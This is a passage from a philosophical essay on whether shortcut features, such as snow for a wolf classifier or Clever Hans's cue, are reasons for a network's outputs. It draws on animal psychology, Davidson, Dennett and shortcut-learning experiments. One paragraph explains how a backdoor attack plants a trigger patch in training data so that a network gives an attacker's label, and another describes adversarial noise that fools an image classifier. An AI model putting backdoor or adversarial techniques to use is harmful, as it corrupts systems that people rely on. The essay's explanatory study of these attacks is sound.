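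If Hans had kept tapping after he stopped wanting carrots, that alone would not have shown that he tapped from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that researchers in some experiments on people have mistaken goal-directed actions for habits because the reward never really lost its value. In those experiments, participants ate one of two foods until they were full and then had a chance to earn more of it. Someone who kept pressing the key might have been planning to eat the food later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Most of their 107 participants then responded in a goal-directed way, and habit-like responding was more common among those for whom the devaluation had been less effective. Hans might have kept tapping to avoid a scolding, since von Osten scolded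 him for wrong answers.

Even a clear reduction in tapping would not have shown why Hans stopped when the questioner's head jerked up. He might have tapped to get carrots but stopped automatically. An experimenter could have tested this by giving him a carrot only when he tapped once more after the jerk, and watching how he adjusted.

Some evidence suggests that horses can adjust quickly in such situations. In *Whoa, No-Go*, Evans, Cameron-Whytock and Ijichi (2024) trained twenty horses on a task that required them to withhold a response when a signal came on. The horses improved immediately once errors led to a time-out, which suggests that they had already learned the rule but had no reason to follow it while mistakes went unpenalized. The study was not a devaluation test and is not direct evidence about Hans, but it makes it harder to assume that a horse's response to a stop signal must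 be a reflex.

If Hans had passed both tests, the head movement could plausibly have been his reason for stopping. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that animals can have reasons for action that are tied to particular contexts, without having general conceptual abilities. She requires that the animal be able to make mistakes and that its reasons be coherent to some extent, but not that it be able to use what it knows in every kind of inference. A horse that looked for the head movement, stopped tapping when it saw it, and gave this up when it no longer wanted carrots would plausibly meet these requirements, though its reason would concern when to stop and not what three and four make.

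If Hans had failed the tests, that would not clearly have shown that he had no reason to tap. An experienced driver brakes at a red light from habit, without thinking of collisions or fines, and most people would still say the red light was her reason for braking. One reply is that she would not brake if she knew the light was broken and a police officer was waving her through. She still guides her habit in the sense Di Nucci describes, because she is ready to intervene. A rat that keeps working for food it would refuse to eat does not seem to guide its habit in this way.

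The case for a goal-directed reason is weaker for the wolf classifier than for Hans. The classifier receives no reward for its labels after training, so there is nothing to devalue, and on Butlin's view it never had goals. For it to have a reason, its labelling would have to be more like a judgement than an action. It would have to "take" the animal for a wolf because of the snow, as the birdwatcher took the bird on the lake for a duck.

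### Mental causes that are not reasons

Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could distinguish behaviour that a state causes independently of its content from behaviour caused by a state with no content. They doubt that any test could do this unless the state can also control behaviour that is rational in light of its content. The problem applies to judgements as much as to actions. The distinction is easier to draw in people because many of their beliefs and desires do work rationally, so human minds provide the clearest examples of non-rational causation.

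In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), Davidson describes a young man whose wish to have well-shaped calves leads him to believe that he has them. The wish gives him a reason to want the belief, since holding it would be pleasant, but no reason to think it is true. One mental state has therefore caused another without being a reason for it, and Davidson holds that irrationality of this sort always involves such a cause.

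This creates a difficulty for Davidson's theory, because he thinks we identify mental states partly by their rational connections to one another. If a wish can cause a belief without supporting it, it is not obvious why we should still call this one mental state causing another rather than a blind physical event. Davidson answers with a case involving two people. Someone who wants you to come into his garden grows a beautiful flower there. You see it, want a closer look, and go in. His desire caused yours, but it was not your reason for wanting to see the flower, and you may not have known about it. This is easy to understand because the two desires belong to different minds. Davidson suggests that a single mind can contain partly separate groups of attitudes, each mostly coherent, and that a state in one group can affect a state in another the way one person affects another.

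Davidson also separates the irrational from the merely non-rational. A wishful thinker fails to meet standards that apply to him. If a blow to the head had given him the same belief, those standards would not apply to the cause. Both beliefs have non-rational causes, but only the wishful thinker's is a failure of reason. The wolf classifier could be irrational in Davidson's sense only if it had a background of mostly coherent attitudes. If it has none, its response to snow is more like the belief caused by the blow.

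An experiment on shoppers is closer to a shortcut case than wishful thinking is, because it involves an irrelevant feature of the items people were judging. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes how 52 people in a shop were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People favoured those further to the right, and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied it when asked directly whether position might have had an effect.

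If Nisbett and Wilson are right, position explains the shoppers' choices but was not any shopper's reason for choosing, since none of them took being on the right as a sign of quality. This is a human example of what the "no reason" diagnosis claims about shortcut cases. A feature can systematically determine what people say about quality without any of them judging quality by it.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks question this interpretation in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. They point out that people probably inspected the stockings one pair after another. Someone who switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than their current favourite will tend to end up with the final pair. On this account, position affected only the order of the comparisons, and the choice rested on a conscious judgement of quality. If so, the shoppers were reporting their real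 reasons, and their denials that position mattered were less foolish than they seem.

Both sides can accept that position influenced the shopper's choice, but they disagree about how. According to Newell and Shanks, position affected the shopper's judgement of quality, and that judgement was the shopper's reason for the choice. Nothing comparable is known to happen in the wolf classifier, though a deeper network might contain intermediate states that could more plausibly count as judgements.

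### Association and inference

When one thought leads to another, the first may be a reason for the second or merely a trigger for it. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum give an account of this difference in "Inferential Transitions" (2018). In an inference, the mind moves from one thought to another because their structures fit a rule built into the way it works. For example, someone who thinks that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, concludes that the match is off. In an association, one thought triggers another because the two have often occurred together, as when "salt" brings "pepper" to mind.

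This distinction can be tested, as Mandelbaum does for unconscious attitudes in "Attitude, Inference, Association" (2016). An association between two things should weaken if they stop appearing together or if one becomes paired with something else. Telling the person that the association is misleading should not affect it. A transition that depends on beliefs should change when the person gets evidence against those beliefs. Mandelbaum argues that some attitudes psychologists had classified as associations respond to the strength of arguments, and so are not merely associations.

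The test applies to someone who takes everyone in a white coat for a doctor. Suppose she learns that the butchers and laboratory assistants in her town wear white coats too. If she had been inferring from a belief that white coats identify doctors, she should stop drawing that conclusion. If the word "doctor" still comes to mind whenever she sees a white coat, that part of the process was an association. She may well have had both, and the inference can stop while the association remains.

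The wolf classifier does badly on this test. Nobody can show it evidence that snow is a poor guide to species, because its only input is a photograph to be labelled. Its response to snow changes only if someone retrains it, for example on pictures of huskies in snow, which resembles the way new pairings weaken an association. This supports the view that snow triggers the classifier's answer but is not its reason for giving it.

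However, the result is weaker than it looks. A person's white-coat inference responds to counter-evidence because she can get the evidence in another way and apply it to her belief. The classifier has no other way to get evidence, so it could not have passed whether or not its step from snow to "wolf" was an inference. Also, not all inferences change in response to counter-evidence. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, the rules of inference are part of the mind's architecture, and evidence changes the beliefs that the rules operate on. Someone who thinks the classifier reasons from snow could say that its weights contain the rule "if snow, then wolf", and that we should no more expect evidence to change this rule than to change a person's basic logic.

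That reply requires a different account of inference from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's. In their account, rules of inference apply to thoughts because of their logical structure, whatever the thoughts are about, so the same rule that takes someone from rain to a cancelled match also works for trains and taxes. A rule that applies only to snow and wolves looks much more like a learned pairing. Some philosophers would add that, to make an inference, the classifier must also take the snow to support its answer.

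### Morgan's Canon

Many scientists prefer a simpler explanation to reasoning when the evidence fits both. In animal psychology this preference goes back to Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who proposed in 1894 that we should never explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Hans became a favourite illustration of this principle, now called Morgan's Canon. But Pfungst did not need the Canon to rule out arithmetic, because he had shown directly that Hans's taps depended on the questioner's head movements and not on the sum. The Canon is relevant only to whether Hans tapped from habit or to achieve a goal, which Pfungst's experiments left open, and it would lead us to prefer habit.

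Geirhos and colleagues propose that machine learning researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its performance. This is a sensible guard against hasty conclusions, such as deciding that a network recognises cows when it may be relying on the grass in the image.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner objects to using such principles as though the simpler process were always the likelier one. In "Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum" (2013), he argues that the Canon protects against only one bias, the tendency to see human abilities in animals. It does not protect against the opposite bias, which he calls "anthropofabulation", where people set the standard for a mental ability by an exaggerated picture of human performance. To correct for this, he recommends David Hume's principle that we should explain the same mental operation in the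 same way in people and in animals. By this principle, if a single irrelevant influence proved that a system does not judge quality at all, the shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings would not have been judging quality either.

Adams and Dickinson's rats provide another reason for caution. Before the experimenters devalued their food, a bare link between lever and movement would have accounted for their pressing, and anyone following the Canon would have wrongly chosen that explanation. Morgan accepted that a simple explanation need not be true, and he later added that the Canon does not exclude higher processes when there is independent evidence that the animal has them.

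The machine-learning version of the Canon counts against saying that the wolf classifier recognises wolves. It does not settle whether the classifier reasons badly from snow or does not reason at all, because the same shortcut explains its performance either way. One could extend the Canon by ranking bad reasoning as a higher process than no reasoning, and so prefer to say that the classifier has no reason. But that would only be a default, and evidence about what happens inside a network could overturn it, as the devaluation experiments did for rats.

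## What do experiments show about how shortcuts settle a network's output?

Pfungst found out what Hans was responding to by removing the cue and then producing it on purpose. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did the same to a program that recognised horses, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that measures small patterns of light and dark, summarises them by region, and turns the summary into a weighted score for each type of object. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs commonly used to test image recognition. The two classifiers did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

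The Fisher vector classifier got many of its answers from a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag near the bottom edge, and nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse.

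These edits show that the tag was a cause of the classifier's output. Adding it to the car picture produced the answer "horse" with no horse present, and removing it from the horse picture stopped the classifier from giving that answer. The edits do not show whether the tag was the classifier's reason. If it was, it was a better reason than it looks, because tags do go with horses in the world as this dataset portrays it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues point out. Anyone who knew only those photographs would have been sensible to treat the tag as evidence.

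Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the horse pictures by which parts had mattered to the classifier, and found four patterns. In one group the horse and rider mattered most, and in another the hurdles and other show-jumping scenery did. The tag mattered most in the remaining two groups, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. So a single classifier can reach the same label from a core feature in one picture and from a shortcut in another, and any diagnosis has to apply to particular outputs.

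### What a relevance map measures

The tag came to light through layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a classifier's score for a label among the pixels of the picture. For a neural network, it works like this:

1. Run the picture through the network, recording the activity of every unit and the final score for, say, "horse".
2. Treat that score as the relevance of the output unit.
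3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed.
4. Repeat this layer by layer until all the relevance has reached the pixels.

In symbols, the relevance of unit i is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

where z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above, typically its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and two units supplied three quarters and one quarter of its input, they receive 6 and 2. Each step only divides up what is already there, so the pixels' relevances add up to the original score. Colouring the pixels by relevance gives a heat map.

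Heat maps suggest that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water in the lower half of the picture. In some pictures, the boats themselves received negative relevance because they covered part of the water. If the maps are right, the boats in those pictures counted as evidence against the label "boat".

But a heat map alone does not establish that a classifier used a feature. It describes how one score came about without showing what the score would have been if the feature were absent, and other features might have produced the same label. It also shows which region mattered without identifying which property of that region did, so relevance concentrated on an animal could reflect its shape, colour or fur texture.

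The map also depends on the method used to produce it. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can score many points by opening a tunnel at the side. Relevance propagation highlighted the ball and the tunnel. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output, highlighted the area around the ball but not the tunnel.

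People can also miss a shortcut when they look through heat maps, as they did with the neural network in the horse study. The network needed square pictures, so the programmers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had come to rely on. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed this only after a program had sorted the maps into clusters, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output.

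Even a perfectly accurate heat map could not identify a deviant causal chain. In the hypothetical jolt classifier, the animal's shape sets off a surge, and the map would trace some of the relevance back through that surge to the animal. It would therefore look much like the map of a classifier that recognised wolves by their shape. The two classifiers could be told apart only by replacing the wolf with a husky.

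### A shortcut in the silences

Shortcuts occur in sound as well as pictures. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examined the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease by voice, in which people with and without the disease describe a picture to an interviewer. Liu and colleagues cut out all the speech and trained a model on the silences, and it distinguished patients from healthy people with 98.9% accuracy. When they filtered out steady background noise, evened out the volume and trained again, accuracy dropped to 63.1%. A model trained on the silences in a set of Mandarin recordings was only 57.3% accurate, so pauses alone reveal little about the disease.

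This shows that a model could learn from the background noise alone, but not that a model trained on people's speech would use the noise, since it might learn from the speech instead. Liu and colleagues addressed this in a separate test, where they trained a model only on the participants' speech and then played it only the interviewers' speech. It still classified the participants correctly 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers may speak differently to someone with dementia, but that would presumably have helped the model with the Mandarin recordings too.

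A doctor who noticed a distinctive hum in the patients' recordings could use it to work out who was ill. The model's output depends on the noise much as her conclusion would, but these tests don't show whether anything in the model corresponds to her noticing the hum and drawing a conclusion from it.

### Why one feature wins over another

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) identifies two properties of a feature that help determine whether a network will rely on it. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in training, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

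To vary these separately, Hermann and colleagues invented a task in which two hidden numbers lay behind each example. They called the more predictive one the core feature: its sign, positive or negative, matched the label 90% of the time. The sign of the other, the shortcut, matched less often or at most equally often. They combined the two into an input of 100 numbers:

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

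Here z_s and z_c are the hidden shortcut and core numbers, w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each number is amplified. Increasing α_s relative to α_c makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

Hermann and colleagues then tested trained networks on 900 inputs that covered the combinations of the two numbers evenly, and measured how closely the networks' answers followed each number. Because the two numbers were correlated in the training data, even an ideal classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut. They therefore defined a network's shortcut bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's.

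When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred this shortcut even when it was less predictive. Networks with more layers had a stronger bias. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. A standard image network shown pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square also favoured the larger shape, even though that shape's colour predicted the label less well. This may help explain why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a picture than the animal does.

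This does not settle whether networks treat features as reasons. Making a circle bigger increases its influence without making its colour better evidence, which could suggest that they do not. But people also give too much weight to whatever is most conspicuous, and we usually call that bad reasoning rather than an absence of reasoning. Availability is also part of what Sandis calls the structuring cause. It explains how a network came to depend on one feature rather than another, but not how the network treats that feature after training.

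### Birds on the wrong background

A network whose answers follow a shortcut may still encode the core feature, like the idle-shape classifier, which registers the wolf's shape but labels by the snow. The closest experimental match is in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which uses Waterbirds, a standard benchmark made by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the type of bird. The combinations of bird type and background form four groups, the smallest of which contains 56 of the 4,795 training examples.

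Kirichenko and colleagues took a network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a very large labelled collection, and trained it further on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, was 98.1%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 74.9%. They then replaced only the last layer, which turns 2,048 numbers from the earlier layers into a score for each label, and fitted the new one on a small set of pictures in which all four groups were equally common. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 92.9%, while the average fell to 94.2%. Because the earlier layers had not changed, their output must already have contained the information needed to tell the birds apart.

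Retraining the last layer adds information about which features to use, so its success does not by itself show that the original network had a good reason and failed to use it. The new last layer learned from newly labelled pictures in which the background did not predict the bird. Earlier researchers had reported improvements even when the new pictures were as unbalanced as the old ones. But in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance in both stages of training and found that retraining helped substantially only when the second set of pictures was better balanced than the first.

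Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues avoids this problem because it leaves the network unchanged. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on pictures of the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training pictures in which bird and background match | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
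|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A background that is always grey cannot indicate the type of bird, so the networks must have been using the birds themselves. The network trained on perfectly matched pictures did almost as well without backgrounds as the one trained on balanced pictures, so it could already label the birds from their appearance without retraining. Hans, by contrast, could hardly answer anything once blinders hid the questioner.

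### Unused or outweighed?

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the network's scores for a complete picture, for the bird alone and for the background alone. The score for the complete picture was roughly the sum of the other two, so the bird contributed to the output even when the background was present, and was not strictly an unused reason. When a waterbird stood on land and the network called it a landbird, the bird had pushed the score towards "waterbird", but the background had pushed it more strongly towards "landbird".

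A consideration can be outweighed without being ignored, as when someone takes a job for the salary despite the long commute. If the Waterbirds network has reasons at all, its mistakes on pictures where bird and background conflict look more like weighing two considerations badly than failing to use one of them. When bird and background agree, both push towards the correct label, so the network's correct answers are partly due to the bird.

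The more a network ignores the core feature, the more it resembles the idle-shape classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on coloured handwritten digits, with the colours matching the labels in 99.5% of cases. Its accuracy on the worst group was 0%, and retraining only the last layer raised this to 80.4%. The digit's shape was therefore recoverable from the network's internal states, although before retraining it had never been enough to produce a correct answer in that group.

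However, recovering information from a network does not show that the network learned it as a feature of the task. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with two-part pictures. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, the shortcut, and the bottom half was a harder image that determined the label. They trained a network on the top halves alone, then retrained its last layer on complete pictures. The network distinguished a 7 from a 9 in the bottom half with 92.5% accuracy, though its earlier layers had never trained on a bottom half. A network trained on both halves, with the shortcut perfectly matched to the label, reached 99%, so it had learned something more about the digits in the bottom half. But when the bottom halves showed coats and dresses, or cars and trucks, training on both halves gave no clear advantage.

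A photograph's pixels also contain enough information to identify the bird, but nobody thinks the photograph has a reason to call it a waterbird. The grey-background test is better evidence than decoding because the network produces the correct label without a newly trained layer.

Much of what the Waterbirds network had learned about birds came from its earlier training on ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues skipped that training, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group only to 53.9%. When they kept it but did not train the earlier layers on Waterbirds, accuracy reached 88.7%. It does not matter where Turri's juror learned to assess the evidence she disregards, but the experiment does not show that a network can learn much about birds from training data that contains shortcuts. On a task about hair colour in photographs of celebrities, by contrast, retraining brought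 accuracy on the worst group to 85.0% without any ImageNet training.

### When the two features share the same units

Later work confirmed that retraining the last layer helps, but also found that the shortcut keeps some influence. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the Waterbirds experiment with similar results and then tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Among lesions without a patch, retraining raised accuracy on malignant ones from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered accuracy on benign ones from 94.3% to 77.7%.

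Le and colleagues then looked at what individual units in the final layers responded to. Some responded to the lesion, some to the patch, and others to the lesion unless a patch was present, in which case they responded to the patch. In this last group, the patch seems to displace the lesion, which would complicate the idea that the network always registers the core feature and the shortcut then outweighs it. But the evidence comes from activation maps of selected units, and Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

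Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the influence of each feature by intervening on the pictures. They used images that joined a handwritten digit, the shortcut, to a photograph of an object, which determined the label. They replaced one half with the same half of another image, recorded how much the output changed, and then did the same with the other half. The core feature's share of the influence is

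E_core / (E_core + E_shortcut)

averaged over many images, where each E is the size of the change in the output. The share was 69.9% in an ordinarily trained network and 81.6% after retraining of the last layer. In a network trained on images where the digits were no guide to the label, it was 95.6%.

Chew and Wang attribute the remaining influence to global average pooling, a common step in image networks that averages each unit's responses over the whole picture. Before this step, each response usually depended on either the object or the digit, according to its position in the picture. Afterward, most of the averages reflected both, and a new last layer could not keep one without the other. When Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a trained weighting of positions, the core feature's share rose to 95.2%.

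Mixing also limits what activation patching can reveal. A researcher needs to change the state that registers the core feature without changing the one that registers the shortcut, but after pooling there may be no single unit where this is possible. In Chew and Wang's network, it would be better to intervene before pooling, where the two states are still separate.

Their figures do not fit the diagnosis that shape is idle either. In the ordinary network, the core feature accounted for more than two thirds of the measured influence on the scores. But a shortcut with a smaller average share may still decide the label when the features conflict.

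Finding a shortcut is often the hardest part. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repair methods under deliberately difficult conditions: there was little data, the shortcut matched the label almost perfectly, and the match persisted in the pictures used to choose each method's settings. Most of the methods, including retraining the last layer, require someone to say which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with the correct information and once with groups found by the clustering technique that Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced. The clustering worked poorly when the features were complex or exceptions to the shortcut were very rare.

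The most consistently effective method was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It alters training pictures so that the network's answer changes, then adds them to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Like the pasted source tag, these pictures test the effect of changing one thing while the rest stays the same. A successful repair is good evidence that the shortcut was influencing the original network. But the repair also produces a different network, so the repaired network's ability to go by the core feature does not show that the original one had that feature as a reason.

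### Adversarial noise and random faults

A shortcut feature affects a network's output because training made the network sensitive to something that predicted the label. Outputs can also change for causes with no such history. If a memory fault alters one of a classifier's weights, the classifier may label a husky "wolf". This is a clear case of non-rational causation, like a belief caused by a blow to the head. The fault's effect does not come from any correlation with wolves in the training pictures, and another fault might just as easily have produced "husky".

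Adversarial noise is a subtler case. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy started with a photograph that a network correctly labelled "panda". They calculated which way to nudge each pixel to increase the network's error, and made changes too small for a person to see. The network then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Unlike the source tag, which had appeared in training pictures of horses, this noise had not appeared in training pictures of gibbons.

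This difference makes shortcut features better candidates for reasons. The horse classifier responds to the tag partly because the tag was a sign of horses in the pictures it learned from. On Butlin's account of functions, training preserved this response because it led to correct labels. A memory fault has no comparable explanation.

Adversarial noise may differ less from shortcuts than it appears to. In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network would assign them to the wrong class, then relabelled them with that class, so that they looked mislabelled to people. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must have contained patterns that help to predict the labels of ordinary pictures, even though people cannot see them.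 If so, some adversarial noise works by imitating features that the network learned as predictors, which makes it more like a forged source tag than a memory fault.

Backdoor attacks belong with shortcuts. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains, an attacker adds a few training pictures that contain a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and gives them all the same label. The trained network handles other pictures normally but gives the attacker's label to any picture with the trigger, whatever else it shows. Although the attacker added the patch deliberately, the network learned to use it just as it would have learned to use an accidental tag, because the patch predicted the label in training.

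However, a history of successful prediction is not obviously enough to make a feature a reason. An animal learns to blink at a tone that regularly comes just before a puff of air to its eye. It has become sensitive to the tone because the tone predicted the puff, but few people would say the tone is its reason for blinking.

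## Does the intentional stance make the shortcut feature a reason?

In an influential theory of belief, which Dennett (1981) sets out in *True Believers*, something has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, however that behaviour came about. An animal that blinks at a tone would then have a reason for blinking if its behaviour as a whole were predictable in this way. If the theory is right, we may be able to tell without looking inside the wolf classifier whether snow is its reason for answering "wolf".

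### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett describes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, we predict what something will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the design stance, we predict what it will do by assuming that it will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption fails and only the physical stance will work.

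The intentional stance has three steps:

1. Work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
2. Work out what it ought to want.
3. Predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

A chess-playing computer is the standard example. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, says that the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent does better by asking which move would be most rational. This seldom identifies a single move, but it usually narrows the legal moves to a handful worth considering.

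Dennett recommends this as a useful method, but he also holds that being predictable in this way, reliably and across a wide range of behaviour, is all there is to being a believer. On his view, a system has a particular belief if and only if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief.

For Dennett, a thing doesn't count as a believer just because we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. We could predict a lectern perfectly by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

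### Real patterns

Dennett argues that beliefs can depend on a strategy of interpretation without existing only in the interpreter's mind. We are free to take the intentional stance or not, but he holds that whether it then works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. They would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements would also have counted as ordering 500 shares in General Motors, and would have had the same effect on the market.

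In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes the idea more exact with pictures made of 900 dots. In each picture, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, but random errors spoil the pattern to different degrees. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, stating the pattern and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has thought of it. A pattern can therefore be real and have exceptions, unless there are so many that listing them takes as many bits as the pattern saved.

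Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the sense that describing someone's beliefs and desires is a very short way to predict what she will do, and is worth the occasional error. The beliefs need not be separate items in her brain, just as a bird's wing can conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

### Zerilli's wolf classifier

Zerilli (2022) applies this theory to trained networks in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He is concerned with people who need to judge whether an automated decision about them was justified, such as prisoners whose chance of parole depends on a risk score. He argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and desires is often enough for them, if it also predicts what the system does.

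On his account, a network that scores prisoners would have two kinds of belief, the facts about a prisoner that its users feed in and the generalisations built into it by training. Suppose its only generalisation is to give a high score if an offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale and the offender is over 21. Anyone who knows this can predict a low score for an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7.

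The wolf classifier fits this scheme. It has learned that snow indicates a wolf, it receives a picture with snow in it, and it concludes that the animal is a wolf. Zerilli calls this "a very pure case of intentional explanation". Snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, so anyone who hears the explanation can see that the answer was unjustified. On this reading, the snow is a bad reason, but it leads to the output in the ordinary way that premises lead to a conclusion, so the reasoning isn't deviant.

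Dennett's rules for assigning beliefs lend this some support. In *True Believers*, he says we should normally credit a system with the relevant truths its experience has made available, and that a false belief needs a special history made up mostly of true beliefs. The wolf classifier has such a history, since an agent that had seen only its training photographs should expect snow to go with wolves.

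Zerilli calls his use of "belief" for machines analogical, meaning that it is neither literal nor a mere metaphor. What he calls a machine's belief plays the same part in interpreting the machine as a person's belief plays in interpreting the person, and he thinks we need no further assumptions about what beliefs really are. The analogy is weaker for desires. A scoring network's goal is to assign scores, and he concedes that this is close to saying its goal is to do what it does.

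Such analogues may be enough for a prisoner to challenge a decision. It is less clear that they amount to having a reason, since a motivating reason is a consideration that someone has, and having it might take more than an analogue of believing. A follower of Dennett could answer that people are in the same position. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes his 1987 summary of the interpretivist approach, according to which there are strictly speaking no beliefs, only a way of talking that we cannot in practice do without. If so, the question about the classifier is whether we can do without talk of its beliefs.

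### One hundred pictures

Suppose we test a wolf classifier on 100 pictures and it answers "wolf" exactly when the picture shows snow. The table compares its answers with the predictions of three descriptions.

| Pictures | Classifier's answer | "It recognises wolves" | "It believes snow indicates wolves" | "It is sorting by snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 wolves on snow | Wolf | Wolf | Wolf | Wolf |
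| 10 wolves on grass | Husky | Wolf | Husky | Husky |
| 10 huskies on snow | Wolf | Husky | Wolf | Wolf |
| 40 huskies on grass | Husky | Husky | Husky | Husky |
| **Answers predicted correctly** | | **80** | **100** | **100** |

"It recognises wolves" does badly by comparison, but it passes Dennett's test for a real pattern. Listing the 100 answers one by one takes 100 bits. Someone who can see the pictures and knows this description needs to learn only which 20 answers are exceptions, and that takes about

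log₂(100! / (20! · 80!)) ≈ 69 bits

plus a few more to state the description itself. The saving depends entirely on snow and wolves going together. If there were 25 pictures of each kind, "it recognises wolves" would predict only 50 answers, no better than tossing a coin, while the two snow descriptions would still predict all 100. A shortcut can pass for recognition on familiar data because there really is a pattern of recognition in the answers, though it vanishes when the data change.

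We can describe the classifier as believing that snow indicates wolves or as sorting pictures by snow, and the two descriptions would make the same predictions however many pictures of wolves and huskies we added. To predict an answer from the belief, we have to assume that the classifier aims to label the animal correctly and draws the obvious conclusion. We then predict "wolf" if there is snow and "husky" if there isn't, just as we would if we assumed only that it sorts by snow.

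Dennett noticed early on that we can exchange beliefs and rules without changing what we predict. A mouse sees a cat to its left and goes right. We can say that the mouse believes it had better not go left if there is a cat there. We can also leave out this belief and say that the mouse follows a rule that takes it straight from seeing the cat to avoiding the left.

### What the tie leaves undetermined

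Dennett accepts that two interpretations of someone can be equally good, with no deeper fact to decide between them. Suppose Brown and Jones have different theories of what Ella believes and wants, and so make different predictions about her, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks both theories may describe real patterns if each predicts well over the long run and neither can be improved by studying the other's successes. The classifier's case is different because the two snow descriptions never predict different answers.

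Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. That comparison does not fit the classifier either, because both scales assign the air a temperature, whereas only one of the snow descriptions attributes a belief to the classifier.

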